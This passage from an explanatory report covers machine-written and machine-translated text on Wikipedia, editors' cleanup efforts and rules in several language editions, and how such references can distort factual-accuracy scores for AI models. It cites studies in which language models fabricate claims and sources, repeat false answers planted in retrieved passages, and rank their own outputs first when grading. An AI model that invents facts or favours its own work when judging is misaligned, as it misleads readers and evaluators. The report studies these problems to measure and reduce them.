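| Tags with a reason of at least four words, not counting links | 63–78% (January and February 2026) | 20–26% (August and September) |
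| Typical number of faults named, where the reason has any words | Five (January 2026) | Two (August) |

By late summer, many editors gave only a link to the noticeboard as their reason for tagging an article. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard, 1,475 consisted only of the link. The three most active editors started doing this first, and others followed about two months later. Excluding those three editors' tags, the share of reasons that were only a link still reached 47% in September.

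A bare link to a noticeboard discussion can be better evidence than a list of suspicious words. If volunteers there have established that Korvald's biographer pasted in a chatbot's answers, they have good grounds to tag all twelve biographies. But the tags then all depend on one judgment about one person. If that judgment is wrong, so are all the tags, and an evaluator who treats them as independent findings will be too confident.

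The published list of signs also seems to influence what editors write. Morgenstern and colleagues measured this with Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows as a text gets longer:

V = K × N^β

V is the number of different words, N is the total number of words, and K and β are fitted to the data. With a higher β, more new words appear as the text gets longer. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the list and 0.60 for the others, so doubling the amount of text would add about 36% more different words in the first group and 52% in the second. The editors who cite the list may simply be terser in general. But if the list narrows what they look for, they will tag more consistently and also tend to overlook machine-written text without the listed features.

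Many of the faults that editors name are not specific to language models. The coders ended up with 472 labels for these faults, of which 158 describe something out of place in an encyclopedia, such as a promotional tone, which a press officer writing by hand can also produce. Another 46 labels concern inaccuracy, including invented citations and ISBNs with invalid checksums. A tag that cites inaccuracy is more useful to an evaluator than one about style, because it identifies something in the article that may be false, whoever wrote it.

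### Newer tools

Since 5 December 2025, Wikipedia's edit filter, a program that compares each edit with a set of patterns as somebody makes it, has looked for possible machine-written text. On 16 September 2026, editors added patterns for citations that may come from a chatbot. Some chatbots add a recognizable piece of text to the links they supply, and a separate script highlights links that contain it. An editor who adds such a link probably found the source through a chatbot, which the rules allow, but may still have written the sentence themselves.

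Paste Check went live for all users of English Wikipedia on 24 September 2026. When somebody pastes text into VisualEditor, Paste Check looks for hidden data that the major chatbots attach to copied text and warns the user if it finds any. This could stop newcomers who don't know the rules. But it can't recognize text that has lost the hidden data, for instance because somebody retyped it or passed it through a plain text editor. It also doesn't check text added through Wikipedia's other editing window or text already in an article. The Vermont data end in the month Paste Check launched, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

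An AI source verifier uses a language model to compare a sentence with its cited source. An editor could use it to check the claim about Korvald's prize without reading the whole newspaper profile. This is the most important check for factual accuracy, and it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the sentence. However, it needs the source's text, which rules out many books and paywalled articles. The model can also misjudge whether a passage supports a claim, so an editor still has to read the passage. Like any citation check, it misses errors in the source itself.

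### How well the cleanup works

Editors can delete an article quickly once they find it, but finding it can take years. Wiki Education's review in the summer of 2025 covered articles created as far back as 2022. In August 2025, Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid", partly because machine-written articles that do not qualify for it can stay up for a week while editors discuss them.

Articles that editors never find matter far more to an evaluator who downloads a snapshot than articles that editors delete after a week. Suppose people post 600 machine-written articles a month, and editors delete 300 of them after a week, delete 150 after six months, and never notice the other 150. The table shows how many of these articles a snapshot would contain after two years.

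| What editors do | Articles posted per month | Time on Wikipedia | Articles in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them after a week | 300 | 1 week | About 70 |
| Delete them after six months | 150 | 6 months | 900 |
| Never notice them | 150 | Since posting | 3,600 |

In this invented example, half the articles disappear within a week, yet almost four-fifths of those in the snapshot are ones that nobody noticed. If editors deleted that half in a day instead of a week, the snapshot would contain about 60 fewer articles, while finding one-third of the unnoticed ones as soon as they were posted would leave 1,200 fewer. The same pattern holds whenever some articles escape notice for years. Snapshots also never change, so if an editor removes the mention of Korvald's prize the day after the snapshot is taken, the evaluator's copy will still contain it.

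Tagged articles can also remain in a snapshot, because a tag only marks an article for someone to fix. Wiki Education needed about half its staff for a month to review 178 articles, and the Vermont data contain about 66 times as many tagged pages. Volunteers can be less thorough, and they can delete a bad article without checking every sentence, but three people can still tag pages much faster than anyone can check them. The study does not report how many of the pages were later repaired, so the size of the backlog is unclear.

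The number of volunteers available for this work was already a concern. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analyzed English Wikipedia's edits from 2001 to July 2025 and found that a shrinking core of people does a growing share of the work on governance pages, which include policies and WikiProjects. They found little evidence that ChatGPT's release had changed this trend. Their data end before the G15 deletion rule and most of the tagging, so they do not show how volunteers coped with either. Ordinary editing may not fix what these volunteers miss. Reeves and colleagues cite a finding by Das and colleagues that half of all Wikipedia articles never improve in the long run.

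The number of editors wrongly accused of using AI is also unknown. Volunteers warn in the AI Cleanup guide that heavy users of language models recognize machine writing about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one innocent editor. The warning is sensible, but the arithmetic is wrong. The share of tags that are mistaken depends on how many of the pages checked are machine-written, as it does for a detector's flags.

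If 5% of pages were machine-written, a volunteer as accurate as the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' main test would get about 38% of their tags wrong. If 20% were machine-written, they would get about 11% wrong. Volunteers do better than this when they focus on suspicious accounts or check the sources before tagging. They may do worse when they judge by style alone, because the readers in the test were unusually skilled.

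The 2026 decline in Pangram's flags might mean that the rules work, but it could also be due to improved models. Following a random sample of new articles for a year would give better evidence, if reviewers checked the sources without knowing which articles carried a tag. This would show how many bad articles editors catch, how quickly, and how often they are wrong.

### Arguments over the strict rules

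One objection to the ban is that it also excludes good text. The Wikipedia editor Richard Knipel used ChatGPT to draft an article called "Artwork title" on 6 December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, and other editors kept the article. In 2023, Knipel and Andrew Lih, another longtime contributor, worried that Wikipedia was losing its early boldness and resisting change by reflex.

Supporters of the ban reply that the experiment burdens reviewers. A model can produce an article in a minute that a volunteer may need hours to check. In the discussion about speedy deletion, one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". This argument is strong for text that nobody has checked, but weaker when authors have compared every sentence with its source, as Wiki Education asks them to do. The guideline does not exempt authors who do this.

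Another objection to the ban is that Wikipedia already had rules against unsupported claims. According to the information page, editors could remove machine-written text under those rules alone. But the ban lets them remove it without first finding a specific fault in each article, which matters when most of the faults lie in sources that take a long time to read. This mostly helps tests of factual accuracy. Editors will delete some true statements along with the false ones, so a model may lose points for stating facts the article no longer contains, but fewer false statements will count as correct.

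Some editors want stricter rules. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he likes the spirit of the guideline but that it does not go far enough. The copyediting exception is a weak point because, according to the guideline itself, a model asked for small corrections can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it. But a ban on AI copyediting would be hard to enforce, since corrected spelling leaves almost nothing to detect.

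The ban may also lead people to hide their use of language models. According to the information page, editors should mention any such use in their edit summaries. As an example of how volunteers can be certain of a text's origin, the page describes someone who has created many articles and admits, when asked, that a model wrote them. Under the ban, that person can lose all the articles by admitting this and may keep them by lying. Hannah Clover, a former Wikimedian of the Year, praised the guideline to Adair for being simple and clear, and a clear rule probably does stop people who want to follow it. Those who ignore it now have less reason to label their text, so volunteers and evaluators will have to rely more on checking sources.

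## What happens in other languages and in translated articles?

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors, articles and rules, so a finding about English Wikipedia may not hold for the others. There are more than 340 editions, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (September 2025). *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatically generated Wikipedia content, notes that material added to one edition may not reach the others, even when the languages are similar. The amount of machine-written text also seems to vary, since Brooks and colleagues' detectors flagged a smaller share of new articles in French, German and Italian than in English.

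Some Wikipedia communities that ban machine-written articles still let editors use a language model to translate articles from other language editions. These translations can copy errors from the original or add new ones.

### Bans that leave room for translation

German Wikipedia's ban is broader than the English one. In a vote that ended on 15 February 2026, its editors prohibited text that a language model had created or edited, both in articles and on discussion pages. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* gives the result as 208 to 108, or 65.8% in favor. Some opponents thought such a far-reaching rule should need a two-thirds majority, which the vote narrowly missed.

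German editors also may not cite outside texts that are recognizably machine-written. This could keep out some errors that an ordinary citation check would miss, such as an invented quotation on a news site, but only if somebody notices that a machine wrote the page. Critics of the ban similarly argued that it is unenforceable for Wikipedia's own text without a reliable way to prove who wrote something. Under the policy, administrators should block people only when the evidence is very clear, which is a partial concession to the critics.

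Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May 2026 with a guideline closer to the English one. According to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), editors may not use language models to create or rewrite articles, but may use them to proofread their own text and search for sources. Korean Wikipedia allows more, and its community has built a translation and drafting tool, WikiVault.

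| Edition | Writing an article with a language model | Translating from another edition |
|---|---|---|
| English | Prohibited | Allowed if the translator knows the source language well enough to check the result |
| German | Prohibited | Allowed if the translator fully checks its accuracy |
| Ukrainian | Prohibited | Allowed if the translator knows both languages and checks the result carefully |
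| Korean | WikiVault can draft an article, which the user must check | WikiVault can translate an article, up to a daily limit, and the user must review it |

Comparing a translation with the original article won't reveal false claims that were already in the original. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that English Wikipedia also expects translators to check the original article's sources, which takes much longer.

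### The Open Knowledge Association

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) is a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, describes the project in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), published on Diff, a blog for the Wikimedia movement. In three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles, about half of them in Spanish and Portuguese. A translator chooses an article, has software draft the translation, checks the facts and citations, and publishes it from a personal account. OKA at first relied mostly on ordinary translation programs, then moved to language models because they handled complex sentences better.

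In early 2026, editors of English Wikipedia found that some of these translations contained errors the software or the translators had added. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family that cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. Lebleu, the AI Cleanup volunteer, found that the page did not mention the family. She then checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose sources were about something else. Other editors complained of broken formatting and of translators whose English was too poor to notice mistakes.

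OKA's working conditions may have contributed. In one job posting, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for someone working full hours. It expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length, which allows two to eight hours for each in a 40-hour week. In OKA's own evaluation in late 2025, 119 articles took 1,068 hours, an average of nine hours each. The posting may be out of date, since it mentions only 1,500 published articles, and the evaluated articles may have been unusually long. Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas. He told 404 Media that some of the problem articles came from people who had produced an unusual amount for the hours they worked, and that this should have been a warning sign.

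404 Media also found a public spreadsheet with instructions for translators to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT, look for improvements in readability, and change the content only after checking the model's claims. An earlier version recommended Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. OKA changed the recommendation a few days before Lebleu spoke to 404 Media, after finding ChatGPT and Claude more accurate in an in-house comparison.

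The editors restricted individual translators but did not ban OKA's translations. A translator who gets four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked without further warning if editors find another example. Editors may then delete that person's work without finding a fault in each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. A translator can therefore publish several bad articles before the rule applies, and the rule depends on volunteers checking sources often enough to give four warnings.

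Zimmermann accepted that errors occur and tightened OKA's instructions. Translators may now translate a sentence only if they have personally checked that an inline source clearly supports it, and they may not expand on the original. In addition to the human review, OKA is having a second language model compare each translation with its original. This comparison could catch an added sentence about the La Bourdonnaye family, but it would not catch a false sentence that was already in the French article. Zimmermann told 404 Media that he would have preferred the restrictions to apply to everyone, not only to OKA's translators.

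In the 119-article evaluation, translators changed 27% of the machine-generated text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the model had introduced. The other quarter fixed weaknesses in the original article, so translation can also stop an error from spreading. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. These figures cover only the mistakes that translators caught. Zimmermann does not report how many they missed, a number that would be more useful to an evaluator.

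He says that editors flagged "well under 1%" of OKA's 10,000 articles for problems of this kind, or fewer than 100. But nobody had checked the sources of all 10,000, and Lebleu found errors in several of the few articles she checked. Unless the articles on her list were much worse than average, the true share with such problems is probably well above 1%.

### How one false sentence becomes two

Suppose a language model has added the false engineering prize to the English article on Edda Korvald, citing a real newspaper profile that does not mention it. The claim could spread like this:

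1. An editor of another edition, say the Korean one, translates the article. The translation software keeps the citation, so the Korean article now contains the prize and the same footnote.
2. The editor compares the two versions and finds no mistranslation. The profile is in Norwegian and available only in a library, so the editor trusts that somebody on English Wikipedia has read it.
3. A volunteer on English Wikipedia does read the profile and deletes the prize. The Korean article does not change, because an edit to one edition has no effect on the text of another.
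4. A journalist writing about women engineers takes the prize from the Korean article without saying so.
5. Somebody adds the prize to the English article again, this time citing the journalist. The sentence now passes verification.

By the end, two encyclopedias and a news story all mention the prize, and anyone comparing them would seem to have three confirmations of a claim that a model made up. The fifth step is the circular reporting that Wikipedia's policy on living people warns about, but it is harder to spot here because the claim has passed through another language.

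Agreement between an article and its translation is very weak evidence that a statement is true. Suppose 5% of the statements in each of two articles are false. If different people wrote the articles from different sources, both would be wrong on the same statement about 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and even then they would seldom contain the same wrong answer. If one article is a translation of the other, both contain the same wrong answer up to 5% of the time, depending on how much the translator corrects.

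### WikiVault and Korean Wikipedia

In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), Korean editors described trusting English sources in much this way. The researchers studied WikiVault, which a Korean Wikipedia editor developed with money and support from Wikimedia Korea. They analyzed edit records from its first ten months, May 2025 to February 2026, and interviewed ten of the 55 people who had used it.

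One of those ten explained why the community wanted such a tool. Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors, so each contributor has about four times as many articles to look after. Korean-language sources are also scarce for many subjects, which makes translation an important way to expand the encyclopedia. Existing tools handled Wikipedia's markup badly, and one editor found it quicker to translate from scratch.

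WikiVault shows an English article next to its Korean translation. Before translating, it cleans up the markup and finds the Korean counterparts of links and templates, which are reusable blocks that produce features such as fact boxes. A language model then translates the text, and the program repairs the links and citations. The editor can change the result before publishing. A second feature searches the web and drafts a new article from what it finds, but over 98% of the edits that the researchers could classify used translation. One editor who drafted an article on a Korean stew found that the search had returned blogs and columns that Wikipedia would not accept, and had to look for sources again.

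The developers require editors to switch WikiVault on in their settings, which was meant to keep people from flooding the encyclopedia, and a notice tells editors to review each translation. The software also tags every edit in the revision history, so researchers could count WikiVault's articles directly, without the detectors that studies of English Wikipedia depend on.

| First ten months | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
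|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.11% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New articles | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Added text, in megabytes | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

On average, each user created about 138 articles with the tool, and nearly 80% of users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used it. The 27% includes citations and markup, which translated articles tend to have a lot of, so the share of actual sentences may be lower. The figures also exclude text that Korean editors wrote with ordinary chatbots. They are not comparable with the estimates for English Wikipedia, because most of this text is translated from existing articles, which people may have written.

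Song and colleagues compared how articles developed but did not measure their accuracy. They matched 4,360 WikiVault articles with others from the same week and broad subject that also had an English counterpart. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer at first and still 65% longer after twelve weeks. In the week they were created, they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have some text removed, perhaps partly because their authors were tidying up. After that, they were no more likely than the matched articles to get regular edits. If editors spend the same effort on an article that is two-thirds longer, they give each sentence less attention.

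People varied widely in how carefully they reviewed their translations. One newcomer compared the English original with both WikiVault's version and Google Translate's. A much more experienced editor usually published at once and planned to review the text later. Another editor noted that 3,366 articles were in the category for unreviewed translations, though some may have come from other tools. Volunteers formed a team to work through the backlog, and on 23 February 2026 the community set a daily limit on each person's use of WikiVault. The researchers' data end that day, so they do not show whether the limit helped.

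In the interviews, one editor said he generally did not question English Wikipedia's references because its editors were well trained in judging sources. Another checked the sources that were freely available online, but many printed works were hard to get in Korea, and using WikiVault meant assuming that the English article's sources were sound. "Ultimately, you have to trust it," this editor said. Walden and colleagues found no support for about 27% of the claims in the main text of English biographies, so that trust will sometimes be misplaced.

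The translations carried over English habits as well as facts. One administrator objected to translations that called an athlete "one of the world's best", which he considered too flattering for Korean Wikipedia even with a source. He also corrected Central Asian names that the English articles had spelled in a Russian style. A test that checks a model's answers against an article with those spellings could penalize the model for using the local form of a person's name.

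On Korean Wikipedia, the amount of new text in articles without an English counterpart stayed fairly steady, and volunteers organized events to write about local subjects, so the edition has not simply become a copy of the English one. One editor traveled to two Korean towns for photographs and material. Another said an article now needs something distinctive to earn the community's highest quality rating, so a good translation is rarely enough. These are mostly the impressions of people who use WikiVault, because the researchers did not seek out editors who avoid it.

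### Editions with few speakers

Many Wikipedia editions have too few volunteers to notice a backlog and vote on a limit, as Korean Wikipedia did. In May 2026, Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles but only three administrators, and only 84 people had edited it in the previous month, according to Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026). The author argues that the number of people available to catch a bad edit matters more than the number of articles. Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines, has over six million articles, but a single bot created almost all of them.

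Some small editions consist largely of text that no fluent speaker has checked. Kenneth Wehr took over the management of Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years before MIT Technology Review interviewed him in 2025. He began by deleting almost everything. Nearly all the articles had come from people who did not speak Greenlandic. The problem predates ChatGPT, which did not exist when he made those deletions. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated for the same magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, which includes the output of older translation programs as well as language models.

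Newer models don't necessarily help much in these languages. According to Diff, a Hindi sentence can take two to three times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, which makes the tools slower, more expensive and less accurate. Only someone who can read the language can find and correct the mistakes.

Translation software has also helped small editions. Across Indian-language editions, the number of articles created with Content Translation, a Wikimedia Foundation tool, rose from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years, and editors delete these articles less often than ones written from scratch. The low deletion rate is mildly encouraging, but it can also mean that few people are checking. In Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026), a report from the movement's annual conference, Kepa Sarasola of the University of the Basque Country credits such tools with enabling minority-language editions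 to grow. He has worked on Basque Wikipedia since 2011 and values being able to choose which parts to translate and which to write afresh. Basque and Greenlandic editors had similar software, and the main difference seems to be whether the people using it knew the language.

### Testing a model in several languages

An evaluator testing whether a model's statements about people are accurate in Korean, Hindi or Swahili might use the Wikipedia edition in that language as the reference. One risk, less common in English, is that the reference is a translation of an English article and the model also learned about the person from English text.

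Suppose a model was trained on the English article before anyone deleted the claim about Korvald's prize. When asked for her biography in English, the model mentions the prize, and a test against a corrected English snapshot counts this as a mistake. When asked in Korean, it makes the same claim, but the Korean article supports it because nobody has updated the translation. The model's Korean score is higher only because the Korean reference is worse. An evaluator who assumed that both references were equally good would conclude that the model is more accurate in Korean.

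Thin articles, by contrast, lower scores. If a small edition has three sentences about Korvald, most of the true statements in a model's biography will count as unsupported. Garbled translations can have the same effect. Even with a good article, an automatic checker such as FActScore's may have trouble because it limits the retrieved passages to a fixed number of tokens. If Hindi needs two to three times as many tokens as English for the same text, those passages would contain only a third to a half as much of the article and might omit the sentence that supports a claim.

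Score differences between languages in such a test therefore reflect both the model's accuracy and the quality of each Wikipedia edition. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, published in *The Signpost* under the name 7804j, Zimmermann argues that Wikipedia can serve AI systems as "ground truth" only while an active community maintains it. By that standard, Gujarati Wikipedia, with 84 active editors, is a much riskier reference than the English edition, however good its individual articles are.

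The Korean and OKA figures do not show how large the effect on scores is, because Song and colleagues counted articles and edits, and OKA counted the corrections its translators made before publication. Measuring the effect would require taking a sample of the claims that a test accepted in each language, checking them against the original sources, and counting the false ones that were also in the English article.

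## How does a machine-written reference change a model's score?

A machine-written article raises a model's score when it contains the same false claims the model makes, and lowers the score when it omits true ones. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect for claims about people. Simple arithmetic suggests the effect could put two models in the wrong order if most of the tested people had such articles, but would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise if only a few did. Experiments with exam questions, translations and news stories give some idea of how often an article and a model would make the same mistake.

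### The formula

Three quantities determine the score:

- a is the share of the model's claims that are true.
- u is the chance that the reference fails to support a true claim.
- e is the chance that the reference repeats a false claim.

The test counts a claim as correct if it is true and the reference supports it, or if it is a shared error. Therefore

measured precision = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)e

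The model's true precision is a, so the test is wrong by

bias = (1 − a)e − au

In the invented biography of Edda Korvald, seven of the ten claims were true, so a is 0.7. Her article left out one of those seven (u = 1/7) and repeated one of the three false claims (e = 1/3). The bias is 0.3 × 1/3 − 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the score of 70% was right only because the two errors happened to cancel.

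The formula assumes that the judge comparing the claims with the article makes no mistakes. FActScore's automatic judge does make some, which add to both u and e.

### Higher or lower scores

The bias is zero when e = au ÷ (1 − a). If 80% of a model's claims are true and the reference omits 5% of those (u = 5%), the score is too high only if the reference repeats more than 20% of the false claims. If 95% of the claims are true, that threshold rises to 95%. A very accurate model therefore almost always scores too low, because it makes few false claims that the reference could repeat and many true claims that it could omit.

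A language model that rewrites an article can change both u and e. If the rewrite drops one in ten of the facts that the tested model would mention, u rises by about ten percentage points. At a = 0.80, this lowers the tested model's score by about eight points. To offset this, the rewrite would have to repeat another 40% of the model's false claims.

Wikipedia supported only 16% of ChatGPT's claims about the least famous people in the FActScore test. If a is 16%, u is 5% and e is 30%, the measured precision is about 40%, two and a half times the true figure. Current models are presumably more accurate about such people, but shared errors can still inflate a score most where a model is least accurate.

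### Differences between models

Evaluators mostly use these scores to compare models, and an error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The omissions behind u tend to affect all models alike. If Korvald's article does not mention her textbook, every model that mentions the book loses a point. By contrast, a model gains from a false statement in the article only if it makes the same false claim, so e can differ widely between models. For two models with the same a and u,

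gap in scores = (1 − a) × (e of model A − e of model B)

The following figures are illustrative. Models A and B are equally accurate, but an earlier model from A's family wrote the articles.

| Model | True precision (a) | u | e | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 30% | 82.0% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 5% | 77.0% |
| B after an improvement | 83% | 5% | 5% | 79.7% |

Model A scores five points higher than B although they are equally accurate. After B improves by three points, it is more accurate than A but still scores lower. B would need a true precision of almost 86% to match A's score.

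A's advantage could be even larger, because a model from its family would probably write about the same facts that A tends to mention. If this lowered u for A from 5% to 3%, A's score would rise by another 1.6 points.

These figures assume that A's family wrote every article in the test. If it wrote only 5% of them, and both models have an e of 5% on the rest, the gap between equally accurate models would shrink from 5 points to 0.25. The improved B would then correctly lead by about 2.4 points. A would overtake B only if A's family had written more than half the articles.

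A gap of 0.25 points is too small for a test like FActScore to detect. With 183 people and about 35 claims each, chance alone can move a score by a point in either direction. Testing more people reduces that noise but not the bias, so a large enough test could show a small false difference with high statistical confidence.

Contamination can also make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. When both models have the same u and e, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − u − e. If u is 5% and e is 30% for both, a true lead of ten points appears as 6.5.

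### Four routes to a shared error

Suppose a language model added the false engineering prize to Korvald's article. A model under test could repeat the claim for any of the following reasons.

| Route | How the false prize gets into the answer | Which models gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | A related model wrote the article, and the tested model makes the same guess | Mainly models from that family |
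| Training | The article was in the tested model's training data | Models trained after the prize appeared |
| Retrieval | The tested model looks up the article while answering | Models that search |
| Copies | Another website took the prize from Wikipedia, and the tested model learned it there | Models that trained on the copy or retrieve it |

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how a reference written by a model from the same family changes a model's score. Seven language models each wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and the study compares each model's accuracy on its own tests with its accuracy on human-written ones. To allow for differences in difficulty, it divides each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models. This relative score was on average 0.103 higher in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding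 when models took their own tests.

The researchers also kept the human-written questions and replaced only the answer key with the tested model's own answers. This raised the relative scores by 0.092 and 0.055. When a model got an answer wrong in the key, it tended to give the same wrong answer in the test, which then counted as correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to this cause, and the rest to the models' style and choice of questions.

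This setup is more extreme than Wikipedia's, because the model under test also wrote the entire answer key. An AI-written Wikipedia article from 2024 would usually come from an older model than the one under test, and a person might have corrected some of it.

The choice of judge can give a model a separate advantage. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first. When an independent program did the grading, the bias was smaller for all three. These tests had no reference translations, so they provide no evidence about repeated factual errors. They suggest that an evaluator should avoid judging claims with a model from the same family as the one under test.

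*HalluLens* (2025) points out that models can pick up false beliefs from their training data, in a discussion of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Those misconceptions appear on many websites, but the false prize may appear in only one article. ChatGPT's low score on the least famous people suggests that a model retains little of what a single obscure article contains, and presumably few of its false sentences.

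When models do remember them, this route favors newer models. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but only the newer one trained on the article with the prize. If the snapshot also contains the prize, the newer model scores higher, and the evaluator may mistake the higher score for progress. The advantage continues after editors correct the live article, as long as the evaluator keeps using the old snapshot.

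A model that retrieves the article does not need to remember it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families on questions paired with a passage containing a planted false answer. In the 2,350 cases where a model answered, it repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave another wrong answer 36.2% of the time, and answered correctly 4.3% of the time. The researchers chose passages meant to mislead, and larger models may be misled less often.

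Models from different makers also stop making independent mistakes when they read the same text. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), models from three vendors agreed with one another at a rate of 0.96 while being wrong 99% of the time, because all the text they retrieved was false. A false sentence in Wikipedia could therefore raise the scores of all models that search and put models that answer from memory at a disadvantage. PerplexityAI, for example, repeated a false claim from Wikipedia about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards.

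Retrieval can also lower a model's score. If editors have deleted the prize from the live article and added Korvald's textbook, a model that retrieves the new version will mention the textbook. An evaluator using an old snapshot will mark that true claim as unsupported.

News sites, other language editions of Wikipedia and personal websites may copy the claim about the prize. The tested model can then find it even if the evaluator blocks searches of Wikipedia. A model is also more likely to remember a claim from its training data if it appears on twenty pages rather than one. No one seems to have measured how often false claims about people spread from Wikipedia this way.

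### Do models from different makers make the same mistakes?

A model can also benefit from an article that another company's model wrote, if both make the same guess. If such matches are common, machine-written articles inflate most models' scores by similar amounts, but if they are rare, the articles mainly distort the ranking, because only models related to the one that wrote the article gain.

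It helps to split e into two parts:

e = chance that the article is also wrong on that point × chance that it makes the same false statement

Multiple-choice tests give indirect evidence of how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

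After accounting for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company raised agreement between models by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. But some closely related models gave almost identical wrong answers. Two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also process images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

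These figures allow a rough check of the worked example. Suppose the article is wrong on half the points where a tested model errs, and that a = 0.80 and u = 5%. The average model, with 60% agreement, then has an e of 30% and scores 82.0%. The close relative, with 97% agreement, has an e of 48.5% and scores 85.7%. The close relative scores 3.7 points higher, but both models score above their true accuracy of 80%. The example's assumption that B's e is only 5% may therefore exaggerate the damage to the ranking and understate the general inflation of scores.

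Unrelated models probably look more alike when they answer multiple-choice questions than when they write biographies. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and a good examiner makes at least one of them tempting, whereas a model that gets Korvald's birthday wrong in a biography could give any of 364 other dates. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

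Faulty answer keys can also make models look as if they share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Chance and the models' preferences for certain letters would explain about five of those matches. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but the overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 could have been chance. All four models gave answers marked wrong on six questions, and Ding warns that a few of the test's questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

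*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found fewer joint failures. Its four models, each from a different family, were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science problems and none of 530 mathematics problems. In two of those six cases, the answer was correct but the grading program had rejected it because of its form. However, a shared error between an article and a model requires only those two to agree, which is a less strict condition than unanimity among four models.

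Open-ended writing is closer to what a biographer does, and the evidence on how much models' errors overlap in such writing is mixed. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to nonexistent code in programs written by language models. About 55% of the invented modules (named units of code) came from more than one model, but only 25% of the other inventions did. *HalluScore* (2026) found that two Claude models overlapped by 61.6% in the questions on which they made up facts, while GPT-5 overlapped with most other models by less than 35%. These figures count failures on the same questions, even if the models gave different false answers.

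*Shared Imagination* (2024) reports the experiment most similar to scoring models against an invented fact in Wikipedia. A language model made up questions about things that do not exist and chose a "correct" answer to each. Thirteen models from four families picked that answer 54% of the time on average, well above chance. They could not have known the answers, so they must have found the same inventions plausible. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

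One explanation is that models fall back on whatever is typical. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By the researchers' measure, the phrase "computer scientist" is about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong society as with the right one. Another company's model, trained on similar text, could easily make the same guess.

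If this explanation is right, shared errors should be most common for facts with an obvious default, such as an engineer's professional society or a footballer's position. They should be rare for exact dates and relatives' names, which have many plausible answers. A false claim shared by an article and a model may therefore look especially believable.

Human errors seem to be less alike than those of language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Predicting events differs from recalling biographies, so these numbers should not go into the formula. To estimate e for people, researchers could have models from several companies write about the same little-known individuals, check the claims against original sources, and count the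 false claims that recur across models.

### A machine-translated answer key

Huang and colleagues simulated what would happen if language models rewrote the material behind two common kinds of tests. Their first experiment changed the reference translations in Flores, a translation test made up of sentences from English Wikipedia and human translations of them. They kept the English sentences and replaced the translations in eleven languages with new ones by GPT-4o mini. Then they tested three older translation systems, none of them from OpenAI, against both versions.

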